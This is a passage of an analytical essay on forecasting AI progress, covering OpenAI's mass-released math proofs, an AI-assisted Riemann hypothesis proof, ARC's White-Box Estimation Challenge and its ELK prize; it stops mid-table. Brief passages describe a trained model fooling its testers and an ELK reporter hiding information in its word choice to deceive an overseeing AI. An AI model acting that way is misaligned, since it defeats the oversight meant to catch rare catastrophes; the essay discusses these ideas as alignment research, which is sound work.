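The Grand Challenge required the AI to be open source before the contest. Yudkowsky thought this a foolish obstacle, and said he would stand by his 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano's version required an AI built before the Olympiad, so an AI that first managed the 2025 problems in November would have satisfied Yudkowsky's version but not Christiano's.

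Nobody settled the detailed rules for three years. The only resolution rule for Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was that the market would resolve yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged success. In July 2024 its title changed from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025", and traders argued over whether a model that reached gold on the 2024 problems after the event would count. Christiano posted detailed rules before the 2025 contest. The system had to be fixed before 15 July 2025. It had 4.5 hours for each day's problems and would get no partial credit. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. He said he would have given about 10% instead of 8% if systems could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year, and far more if any past Olympiad counted.

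The market price was still 45% in July 2025. When OpenAI announced its result, one commenter thought it didn't yet meet the standards of the bet, while another thought it plainly met Yudkowsky's wording. The dispute faded because the result also met Christiano's stricter version. This was lucky, because if the first gold had come in the autumn, the two forecasters would not have been "predicting the same event", as Christiano put it.

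Christiano attributed his mistake partly to Yudkowsky having picked the prediction he most disagreed with. An opponent who can choose which of a forecaster's opinions to bet against will choose the weakest, so any record of bets may make the forecaster look worse than a random sample of the same opinions would.

### Solutions by the hundred

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that an internal model had written on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Almost all the results came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

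Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 90 solutions to problems on a list of the top 500 in mathematics. AI systems ranked the problems, but the list is probably the closest match to AI Impacts' list of notable conjectures. At a rate of 0.59% a year, mathematicians should settle about three of 500 such problems annually, so the 90 solutions released in one day equal about thirty years of progress.

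On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found together with the model Claude. The hypothesis, often called the most famous open problem in mathematics, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Those points govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

The useful variables for a forecast are now the date and how much effort somebody will spend on the problem. Bergal's curve relates a conjecture's chances of being resolved to its age. Shortening the curve's half-life won't fix it, because in 2026 old and new conjectures were resolved around the same time as a result of what models could do by then. Effort may range from a single prompt for an obscure problem to millions of dollars for a famous one. OpenAI's earlier attempt at the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid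 flow, cost millions of dollars in computing, according to TechSpot. The average result in October used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, according to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

Companies also decide whether to try their models on these problems. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and OpenAI declined. If it had agreed, a forecaster who was right about the model's ability would still have made a wrong forecast for October.

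### What forecasters had expected

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, maintains FrontierMath Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved problems. When the benchmark launched, Epoch AI wrote in *FrontierMath* that AI systems would likely soon solve problems no human had solved. A Manifold market, *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on an unsolved math problem*, asked whether an AI would solve a problem in the benchmark's top tier, "breakthrough", by the end of 2027. The market probability was 49% on 7 March 2026 and 56% on 24 March, when the market had only 28 traders. By April, the market's title was *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on the hardest math problems* and the probability was 51%.

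In April, traders put a 51% chance on AI solving at least one very hard problem on Epoch's list within twenty months. The list includes only problems whose solutions a purpose-built program can check, as Epoch AI's *Open Problems* explains, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not count. The price may therefore be less of an underestimate than it seems. A 51% forecast also scores about the same either way, with a Brier score of 0.24 if the answer is yes and 0.26 if it is no.

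The terms depend on Epoch in other ways. The tiers are based on the opinions of mathematicians, mainly an editorial board, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). The market's creator counts any breakthrough problem that Epoch adds later, so each addition raises the chance of a yes. The creator also defers to Epoch on solutions that people and AI find together, and Epoch changed its policy on those on 16 September 2026, while the question was open. Such solutions are not rare. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, which announced a solution in the "moderately interesting" tier, congratulated two people on it. A question writer who relies on someone else's benchmark should specify by date which versions of the problem list and the rules apply.

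The forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis are easier to judge. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as writing that unnamed forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". If 2035 was their median date for a proof and they assumed a constant weekly chance until then, they gave about a 0.15% chance of a proof in the following week. That is more than ten times the chance implied by the 117-year half-life, so they had taken some account of AI.

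They had also had a strong hint from one of the October papers. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, and the paper proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Before that, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had since worked through the proof. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari's remark that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis. Even so, Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) called November's proof "a huge surprise".

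### What counts as one of the 372

The rate of "solutions or substantial progress" was 372 in 4,000, or 9.3%. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. A forecast that somebody will *settle* a problem should therefore start from about 234 in 4,000, or 5.9%. If the judges will accept only proofs in Lean, the starting rate is lower, because only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Full solutions with Lean proofs could make up anywhere from 5% to 42% of the 372, which gives a rate between 0.5% and 3.9%. OpenAI has promised more Lean proofs, which would raise that rate.

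The starting rate for one question can thus be 9.3% or less than 4%, depending on a word in the resolution criteria. "Progress" is the worst word to leave undefined. The October result on the Riemann zeta function would have resolved "Will there be major progress on the Riemann hypothesis in 2026?" six weeks before the hypothesis was settled.

The rate also depends on who chose the problems and whether anybody counted the failures. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quoted the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI was good at searching long lists for easy problems, with "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". In August, OpenAI published ten results on problems where the main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried. theHigherGeometer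 (2026), a mathematician's social media account, passed on a rumour that the number was about 500.

In other tests, the problems were chosen beforehand. In February OpenAI's model attempted the ten First Proof problems, which the people who posed them had already solved, and OpenAI judged at least five attempts likely to be correct (*First Proof submissions*, 2026). *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) started with 652 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom selected 68 for their interest and difficulty, and five AI systems tried to prove or disprove each in Lean for at most $300.

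| Problems in 2026 | Tried | Successes | Rate | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, February | 10 | at least 5 | 50% | Proof likely to be correct |
| OpenAI's ten results, August | about 500 (rumour) | 10 | 2% | Result on a problem stuck for a decade |
| FrontierMath Erdős, best system | 68 | 2 | 3% | Lean proof or disproof |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% | Solution or substantial progress |
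| The same, full solutions only | about 4,000 | about 234 | 5.9% | Full solution |

Different models made these attempts with different budgets, so the table does not isolate the effect of how the problems were selected. Still, the highest rate is for problems that people had already solved, and one of the lowest is for problems that an expert had picked for being hard. Leech and colleagues also mention a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Anyone who uses one of these rates to forecast progress on a new problem should consider which list that problem would have been on.

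OpenAI's three-hour figure needs similar care because it is an average over the results. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, the total, including failures, was about 32 hours per result.

### The three withdrawn manuscripts

On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts it had released less than a day earlier. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Judges who had to resolve a question on the evening of 6 October could have counted all three as proofs. So judges should decide well after the deadline for making a proof public.

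Three of the 722 papers is 0.4%, but this counts only the errors that came to light within a day, so it doesn't estimate how many of the papers are wrong. The three cases do show that mistakes in such a release are not independent. The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, which asks whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release, so a forecast that its proof will stand is also a forecast about those two. Someone who forecasts how many of the 372 solutions will survive should therefore use a much wider range than they would if the solutions were independent.

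By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues call such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. Few question writers consider how to judge a year-end deadline if someone posts a flawed proof in December and corrects it in February. The simplest rule is to count the date of the corrected version, but this could disqualify a proof whose only error was a misprinted sign. A rule could make an exception for corrections that leave the argument unchanged, but judges would then have to decide what the original argument was.

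Lean removes most of this trouble. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean on a Friday, and that on Saturday independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had accepted every step. People still have to compare the Lean statement with the English, but in the October paper on the zeta function that statement takes only nine lines and uses the standard library's definition, so there is little room for a mistake. A new conjecture in alignment theory may need definitions that no library contains.

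### Using these rates in alignment theory

Bergal suggested that the mathematical record could inform forecasts about theoretical problems in AI "to the extent that" the two are similar. The October release is a better guide than the 117-year half-life for problems that already have a formal statement, such as ARC's no-coincidence conjecture. Suppose that a company gives such a problem to its newest model every six months during 2027 and 2028, and that each attempt has a 5.9% chance of settling it. The chance of at least one success is

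$$1-(1-0.059)^4=22\%.$$

Keeping the figure constant at 5.9% is a compromise between two effects. A problem that one model has failed to solve is probably harder than average, which should lower the later figures, but models keep improving, which should raise them. The forecaster then has to adjust for the particular problem. An unconditional disproof of the no-coincidence conjecture should get far less than 22%, because it would also prove P ≠ NP. A new conjecture may warrant a higher figure, because the 4,000 problems were ones people had left unsolved, and nobody has yet failed to solve the new one. The forecaster should also consider that the conjecture may be false, since 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples.

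A problem also gets solved only if somebody attempts it. An internal OpenAI model refuted another of ARC's conjectures in December, but a company may never try its best system on a problem that interests only a few alignment researchers.

These rates say little about a problem like ELK, which still lacks a definition of what a model "knows". Before a proof can settle it, somebody must write a formal statement, and other researchers must accept that it captures the problem. A forecaster can ask about the two stages separately, as in this example with invented probabilities:

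> There is a 15% chance that by 31 December 2028 ARC will publish a formal statement and say publicly that a proof of it would solve ELK. If ARC does so, there is a 30% chance that someone will publish a proof or disproof of that exact statement, accepted by Lean, within two years of the statement's publication.

Together these give 4.5% for a formal statement that is then settled on time. If AI gets so good at proofs that the 30% becomes 90%, the total rises to 13.5%, but it cannot exceed 15% unless the chance of an agreed statement also goes up. Perhaps it will, since a model that can write hundreds of proofs can also propose hundreds of definitions and test each one for trivial counterexamples. But someone still has to decide which definition matches what the researchers meant, and no result in the October release is evidence about how quickly people would agree on that.

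## The Alignment Research Center's estimation contest

Nothing can settle ARC's research programme as a whole, but since 2025 the programme has had a numerical measure of progress. ARC compares its methods with random sampling, the obvious way to estimate a neural network's average behaviour, and anyone can measure which gives the smaller error for the same amount of computing. In June 2026 ARC turned this comparison into a public contest, whose prizes grew to $150,000.

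A forecast about this contest's leaderboard would be harder to judge than it should be, because the kind of method that led depended on the network's size, and the organisers changed that size twice.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Suppose a detector labels each of the model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Developers could run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophes, but if these are rare, the count will stay at zero for a very long time. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which knowing the structure of the model and detector helps. The detector flags an output only when three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and somebody has worked out from the internals that the three are independent. The chance of a catastrophe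 is then $(10^{-6})^3=10^{-18}$. Estimating this by counting catastrophes would take about $10^{18}$ samples. Estimating the conditions separately would take about a million samples each, three million in all, and perhaps fewer if someone also understands what makes each condition hold.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's general version of this hope. Take a network $M_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ that reads a context $c$ and a random input $x$. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator $G$, and every setting of the weights has an explanation $\pi$, at most about as long as the weights themselves. For every tolerance $\varepsilon$, they meet three conditions:

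- $G$ takes no longer than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
- Averaged over random contexts, $G$ is at least as accurate as $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)])^2\big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

- $G$ is mechanistic.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, for example, the estimator gets as much time as 10,000 runs take and must do at least as well as 10,000 samples. The context is included because, without it, the explanation could simply be the answer, and $G$ would copy it out.

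ARC believes the principle for a reason close to the no-coincidence idea. For example, rough reasoning might put the average output of a circuit with 100 input bits at 0.5 when the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference is too large to be luck, something in the circuit causes it, and the explanation can include that cause. Several gates might share the same inputs. Or only the first ten bits might matter, and the circuit might happen to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Nothing explains that 49%, but an estimator given the fact that only ten bits matter can try all 1,024 combinations.

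Michael Winer, in his personal account on the Alignment Research Center's blog, describes the rule for "mechanistic" estimators as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, whether of the whole network or of any part. He worries that training may have shaped a model to fool its testers. Suppose rough reasoning suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network then outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that someone tries. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would give $100/2^n$, where $2^n$ is the number of possible inputs, because it counts the hundred known outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest. A mechanistic estimator may still choose at random which inputs to examine.

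Adopting this principle gave ARC its first benchmark for its progress. ARC could then check, for one kind of network at a time, whether a mechanistic method had matched sampling.

### The task and the score

ARC started with networks whose weights are random. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reported a method, cumulant propagation, that beats sampling on wide ones. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the simplest kind of neural network.) Cumulants are statistics of a distribution. The first is the mean, the second covers variances and covariances, and the third measures how lopsided the distribution is. The cumulants of the inputs are known because the inputs follow a known distribution. The method uses the weights to estimate the cumulants of each layer in turn, ending with the mean of the output. It doesn't run any inputs through the network. Including more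 cumulants usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes more compute, and the method breaks down as networks get deeper.

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited the public to do better. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer, over normally distributed inputs. They may use any method, including sampling, and as much help from AI models as they like. The error is the average squared difference from a reference value, which the organisers got by sampling with about 15,000 times a contestant's computing budget. AIcrowd, the competition platform that hosts the contest, multiplies the error by the share of the budget used, but never by less than a tenth:

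$$\text{score}=\text{error}\times\max(0.1,\ \text{computing used}/\text{budget}).$$

Lower scores are better. Plain sampling is a convenient baseline because it gets about the same score whether it uses all of the budget or a tenth of it. Halving the number of samples doubles the error but also halves the multiplier.

The budget is measured in arithmetic operations, so fast hardware gives no advantage. It grew thirtyfold over the contest, but the networks grew too, and in every round it was enough for about 65,000 runs of the network.

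| Round | Width and depth | Budget (operations per network) | Error of a basic formula method ÷ error of sampling at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 × 8 | 68 billion | 0.11 |
| Phase 1 | 256 × 32 | 272 billion | 1.04 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 × 16 | 2,199 billion | 0.12 |

The last column comes from a grid of such ratios that the participant jamesrahenry posted in the forum thread *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*. A basic formula method easily beats sampling on the warm-up and Phase 2 networks and roughly ties with it on the Phase 1 networks. These comparisons give sampling only as much computing as the formula method uses, which is under 4% of the contest budget. Sampling improves with more computing but the basic formula method does not, so contestants needed a much better formula at the full budget.

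According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), $50,000 of the prize money was for Phase 1 and $100,000 was for Phase 2. Four-fifths of the money was for the best scores, and the rest was for the best algorithmic contribution, which ARC would judge.

### Phase 1 favoured sampling

AIcrowd does not appear to have published a final ranking for either phase as of early December 2026, so the scores below come from the public leaderboards and participants' own reports. The prizes depend on a later run on new networks, which could change the order.

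In Phase 1, the grader's plain sampler scored 647 billionths. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) surveyed the methods that participants had published by 18 August. The best valid ones scored just over 90 billionths, about seven times better than plain sampling. All of them ran inputs through the network and averaged the results. Most used a quasi-Monte Carlo method, replacing random inputs with a fixed set of 66,048 spread as evenly as possible over a sphere in 256 dimensions.

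Entries that avoided sampling did badly. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* reports about 1,650 billionths for a modified form of cumulant propagation, two and a half times worse than plain sampling. The team entered it to try something mechanistic, and also submitted a separate entry designed to score well. That entry got 91 billionths with the fixed set of inputs. It also used formulas, in a mechanistic estimate of the ninth layer that the team used to correct the sampled answer, reducing the final error by 17.6%.

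The top entry on the public leaderboard scored 18 billionths with an unpublished method. Its compute use looked like that of a quasi-Monte Carlo entry. Two entries had been far ahead of it, one with a score below a tenth of a billionth, but they disappeared when AIcrowd rescored the leaderboard. Several participants had already argued that no legitimate method could reach such low scores.

| Entry | Phase | Method | Score (billionths) | Compared with plain sampling |
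|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1 | Random inputs | 647 | – |
| Team Puffi, mechanistic entry | 1 | Cumulants | 1,650 | 2.6 times worse |
| Team Puffi, score entry | 1 | Fixed inputs, corrected by formulas | 91 | 7 times better |
| Public leader, 18 August | 1 | Unpublished | 18 | 35 times better |
| Plain sampling | 2 | Random inputs | 1,200 | – |
| ARC's example program | 2 | Means and covariances | 393 | 3 times better |
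| 504aldo | 2 | Cumulants | 5.4 | 220 times better |
| Public leader, 10 September | 2 | Unpublished | 2.7 | 440 times better |

### Phase 2 favoured formulas

The organisers then changed the network. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* acknowledged that the best Phase 1 methods had tended to be variations of sampling, and said the new network was wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

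The change worked. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, is the most detailed account of Phase 2. 504aldo ranked about tenth in early September, with a score of 5.4 billionths. The method tracks the third cumulant, which for 1,024 neurons is a table of about a billion numbers, too large to handle directly. ARC's own algorithm for it would have used 3.7 times the budget. 504aldo found ways to compress the table, and also a substitute for the fourth cumulant that took little computation and halved the error. The finished program used a quarter of the budget. The AI model Claude wrote all of the code, under 504aldo's direction.

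504aldo's 220-fold advantage over sampling comes partly from the discount for using less computing. Its error alone is about 56 times lower than the error from sampling with the full budget. Better sampling would probably not have closed the gap. If the best published Phase 1 methods had kept their sevenfold advantage on the new network, they would have scored about 170 billionths, thirty times worse than 504aldo. A method with the Phase 1 leader's 35-fold advantage would still have scored six times worse.

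In September, nobody outside the leading teams knew how they had got their errors below 3 billionths. 504aldo thought their scores implied that they had more information about the fourth cumulant than the published methods did. That suggests they used formulas, but this is an inference from their errors and compute use.

### What ARC had expected

In June, before any of these results, ARC stated publicly that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms for the problem to avoid black-box sampling entirely. In July it made a milder forecast for the Phase 1 network. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), ARC expected cumulant propagation to "probably beat quasi-Monte Carlo in the long run".

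Sampling won Phase 1, but that can't refute ARC's claim, which is about the best *possible* algorithm. A contest shows only the best algorithm that entrants found in a few weeks. Mathematicians have been refining quasi-Monte Carlo for decades, while cumulant propagation for neural networks is new, so sampling could easily win early contests even if mechanistic methods eventually beat it. A mechanistic win in Phase 2 would not prove ARC right either, because there may be a better sampling method that nobody has tried.

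The result still counts against ARC's expectation, because it was more likely if the expectation was wrong. Suppose that someone began with 85% confidence in it, and thought sampling had a 60% chance of leading Phase 1 if it was right and a 95% chance if it was wrong. (These numbers are invented.) Their confidence should have fallen to

$$\frac{0.85\times0.60}{0.85\times0.60+0.15\times0.95}=78\%.$$

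If they then gave formulas a 90% chance of leading Phase 2 if ARC was right and 60% if it was wrong, a lead for formulas would raise their probability that ARC was right back to 84%. The 60% is high because the organisers had chosen a network that favoured formulas. The same result would have been stronger evidence if the organisers had chosen the network before they saw who won Phase 1.

trim_qewas, a participant whose work jamesrahenry describes, ran a more informative test than the leaderboard. trim_qewas replaced the approximate quantities inside a formula method with their true values to see how good such a method could get. With perfect means and covariances in every layer, it would have scored 55 billionths. Adding the true third and fourth moments of each neuron lowered this to 8.2. In a later blog post, jamesrahenry concluded that formulas could not have won Phase 1, because even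 the improved version would at best have tied for second. But AIcrowd has since removed some of the scores in that ranking, and 8.2 would now beat the leading score of 18 billionths. This doesn't show that ARC's expectation is right, because nobody knows how to compute those true values within the budget, but Phase 1 did not rule that expectation out.

ARC's expectation can't be scored, because "strongly expect" isn't a probability and "best possible" has no date. A checkable version would be about the best entry at a stated time. It would also have to define sampling, and a judge would need rules for several hard cases. ARC once offered the rule of thumb that a mechanistic method avoids random and pseudorandom sampling. A fixed set of inputs arguably passes this test, and *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) called the switch to one a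 "mechanistic step". By Winer's rule the switch isn't mechanistic, because using a fixed set means assuming that the inputs left out would behave like those in the set. Another participant trained a neural network on the sampled averages of half a million random MLPs and submitted it as a predictor. The network does no sampling when it runs, but it learned everything from samples. Team Puffi's 91-billionths entry used both kinds of method.

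### A forecast written on an earlier version

Besides the network, the organisers changed the budget, the discount, the software that counts operations, how work done outside that software counts towards the budget, and the closing date. Most of these changes made the contest fairer. For example, the software had not counted the additions in one operation, which roughly doubled the budget of anyone who noticed. A participant who had used this reported it and declared their own high score invalid. Phase 2 then banned all calculation that the software does not count.

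Even fair changes to the scoring rules can reverse how a forecast resolves. An early version of AIcrowd's challenge page set the lowest multiplier at 0.5 instead of 0.1. ARC's example program for Phase 2 has an error of 3,930 billionths and uses about 2% of the budget. With the multiplier at 0.1, it scores 393, about a third of sampling's 1,200 (lower is better). With 0.5, it would have scored 1,965, well behind sampling. The question "Will ARC's example program beat sampling?" could therefore resolve either way depending on the multiplier, even if the program stayed the same.

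The choice of network matters just as much. Someone who forecast in early June that the final winner would avoid sampling knew only about the 256 × 8 network, on which formulas do well. The forecast would have looked poor two weeks later and good again after the second change, though the underlying science had not changed. A forecaster can give separate probabilities, perhaps 90% if the last network is at least 500 wide and at most 20 deep, and 35% otherwise. Another option is to fix the version in the question and have the judges run the published programs themselves. AIcrowd similarly kept a separate leaderboard for each round and promised to rescore earlier entries after any major change to the cost accounting.

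The contest's dates also changed. The challenge page listed 19 September as the end of Phase 2 and 1 October as the date for results. But Phase 2 ended on 17 October, and a participant's forum message gives 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. A forecasting question that closed at the end of October and relied on the official results could not have been resolved when it closed.

Forecast questions about the number of good entries are a bad idea in any contest where people share code, because copies can inflate the count. After 504aldo published the program, a commenter counted 13 exact copies submitted from other accounts.

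### Better scores without better understanding

People can often improve a benchmark score in ways that have little to do with the research goal, and Phase 1 provides an unusually clear example. skye_nygaard ran the same fixed set of inputs through the same networks with two ways of multiplying matrices. The error was identical to three significant figures, but the more efficient multiplication improved the score by a factor of 1.54. This would have looked like progress on the leaderboard, although nobody had learned anything about neural networks.

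Some people also tuned their programs to the 50 public test networks. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a participant pointed to an entry whose compute use varied across the public networks but was exactly the same on every private one. jamesrahenry reports that the public networks were also unusually easy, by a one-in-five-hundred coincidence. Testing the final entries on new networks should solve this problem, but it won't prevent the multiplication trick, which works on any network and which the organisers explicitly allowed in Phase 2.

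A deeper problem is that a method can beat sampling without being mechanistic. ARC had hoped that beating sampling by a definite margin might come close to ensuring that a method was mechanistic, but Hilton and colleagues note that quasi-Monte Carlo methods often reach that margin without being mechanistic. They pursued the conjecture that was disproved in December partly because AI systems are much better at working with a formal target of this kind than with the undefined word "mechanistic". They still sometimes find the margin a useful target to give to AI systems, but no longer treat it as a priority.

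The distinction matters because ARC wants to use the methods on rare catastrophes in capable models. A sevenfold improvement in sampling wins contests, but in the example of the three conditions it would cut the number of samples only from $10^{18}$ to about $1.4\times10^{17}$. ARC says people should ultimately use whatever works best, but it is betting that no kind of sampling will work for these catastrophes.

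ARC's remedy was the prize for algorithmic contribution. The *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* state that it will go to the method that ARC thinks most improves understanding, and that ARC is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code written by AI. The prize probably measures what ARC cares about better than the score does, but it again requires a judge, which the benchmark had seemed to make unnecessary. A forecaster could ask about both prizes. If the same team wins both, the score and ARC's opinion agree at least on the top team.

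### From random networks to trained ones

Even a purely mechanistic win would apply only to random networks, which are not the networks people worry about. ARC responds with an analogy to proof by induction, where one proves a statement for the first case and then shows that each case implies the next. Hilton calls random networks part of the "base case", since every network has random weights before training. The "inductive step", which he expects to be much more difficult, would be to update the estimate after each step of training.

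In the matching sampling principle, the explanation $\pi$ describes the structure of a particular network. A random network has no learned structure to describe, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats its explanation as empty. The contest therefore tests only half of the principle, and leaves untested whether anyone can find a good explanation and use it. ARC hopes to build the explanation during training, by watching structure appear, in no more time than training takes.

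The winning technique may not carry over to trained networks. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the cumulants it leaves out are small. ARC also studied networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer. It did not expect cumulant propagation to work there, because training could make the omitted cumulants the largest ones. For these networks, ARC developed a different approach, in which the explanation supplies tables of coefficients, and had solved part of the problem by November 2025. A better score on random networks could therefore come entirely from techniques that fail on trained ones.

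The accuracy is also the wrong kind for the eventual use. 504aldo's error before the discount was 21 billionths, which means that a typical estimate is off by about 0.00015. If the output were a detector's 0 or 1, being off by 0.00015 would completely hide a one-in-a-million catastrophe.

None of this makes the contest useless as evidence. If nobody could match sampling even on random networks, ARC's approach would be in serious trouble, and a good result in Phase 2 makes that failure less likely. It should move a forecast about ARC's whole programme, such as the one Christiano made in 2026, by much less than it moves a forecast about random networks. A question about trained networks would be more useful. Here is one, with an invented probability:

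> On 15 January 2029, three named judges will train 100 new networks, each with 4 hidden layers of 256 neurons, using a training script published and fixed on 1 January 2027. They will test every estimator whose code was public by 31 December 2028. An estimator may use a full record of each training run, and as much compute to prepare an explanation as the training took. The question resolves yes if some mechanistic estimator predicts the networks' mean outputs on normally distributed inputs with a lower average squared error than plain random sampling. Sampling gets as much compute as the estimator used after preparing its explanation. An estimator is not mechanistic if it averages the network's behaviour over a set of inputs, random or fixed, and treats this as typical of other inputs, or if anyone fitted its constants to such averages. The probability of yes is 25%.

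In jamesrahenry's grid, the basic formula method's error on random networks of this shape is already only 2% of the error from sampling. That leaves very little doubt about the base case, so a forecast of 25% here almost entirely reflects the forecaster's view of Hilton's inductive step.

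## Questions settled by a prize, an announcement or a survey

Asking three judges to train a hundred networks is a lot of work for one forecast, so question writers usually choose a proxy, an event that somebody will record anyway. A proxy can mislead because the event may not happen even if there is progress, or may happen without any. People have written forecasting questions about alignment that depend on a prize, a company's announcement or a survey of experts, and all of these proxies can mislead in both ways.

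### The $50,000 prize for eliciting latent knowledge

Metaculus' *Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?* (2022) was about ARC's contest for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge. The question opened on 16 January and closed on 30 January, two weeks before the last entries were due. The 25 forecasters gave a 31% chance that the prize would be awarded. Nobody won $50,000, so the question resolved no on 9 March. The forecast's Brier score was $0.31^2=0.096$.

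According to the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal that overcame the known counterexamples could win $5,000. To win $50,000, it also had to be one that ARC had not considered, and either look promising enough or require a new idea to defeat. ARC would pay amounts in between for promising ideas it had already considered and for new counterexamples. Winning did not require solving ELK, and ARC kept full discretion over the awards. ARC could also make winning harder during the contest, since later entries had to survive any counterexample it posted in the comments.

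*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the Alignment Research Center judged 30 proposals in the first round and gave a total of $70,000 to eight people, including $20,000 to Sam Marks. That was the largest award. The 32 prizes over the whole contest averaged about $7,800.

Marks proposed requiring the reporter's answers to change smoothly. Suppose a thief blocks the camera's view with a screen showing a film of the diamond in its place. The thief raises the screen faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and the video shows nothing odd. The ninth and tenth attempts are nearly the same event, so an honest reporter should answer nearly the same way about both, while a reporter that simulates a human would jump from "stolen" to "safe". Training could penalise such jumps. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that stores its beliefs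 as sentences. Adding the word "not" hardly changes the predictor's state but reverses the sentence's meaning, so the honest reporter would be the one that jumps.

The most popular idea was to reward a reporter whose answers helped a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could defeat the simple version by hiding information in its choice of words. ARC gave entries that proposed the simple version only an honourable mention, because it thought a reporter could almost always hide information in some such way. Entries that blocked this trick won prizes. ARC could break them only by assuming that the reporter could hide information in facts nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. So whether an entry won a prize could depend on which assumptions ARC considered substantial.

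The no showed that no eligible outsider had, within a few weeks, sent in an idea that ARC considered both new and very good. It was weak evidence about progress. ARC learned some new tricks and counterexamples, but most entries followed approaches it had already considered, and they overlapped more than it had expected. Since the top prize was for ideas new to ARC, each idea it had already thought of made a yes less likely. If its researchers had been less thorough in 2021, someone might have won $50,000 for the same proposal. Work on the problem also continued after the prize. ARC later published a paper on reasoning about quantities as if they were independent until someone finds a connection, and called this open problem central to its approach to ELK.

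Progress on ELK could easily have happened without the prize being awarded. ARC would have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board. If his idea had been good enough for $50,000, the question would still have resolved no. The question could also have resolved yes without anyone learning more about ELK, if ARC had paid $50,000 for a proposal that looked new and a reader had later shown that it was an old proposal in different notation, which a known counterexample defeats.

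The answer to any question about how much prize money will be awarded depends partly on how generous the judges are. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano report in *From Announcement* that they had planned to pay $5,000 in an earlier alignment prize, but paid $15,000 after receiving over 40 entries and liking them.

### What the 31% says about progress

Let $r$ be the chance that the contest produces major progress. Let $a$ be the chance that ARC awards the prize if there is major progress, and $b$ the chance that it awards the prize anyway if there isn't. A forecaster who gives the prize 31% believes that

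$$ra+(1-r)b=0.31.$$

Many different beliefs satisfy this equation. The values of $a$ and $b$ below are invented, and the last two columns follow from them.

| Prize if there is progress ($a$) | Prize if there is none ($b$) | Implied chance of progress ($r$) | Chance of progress after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
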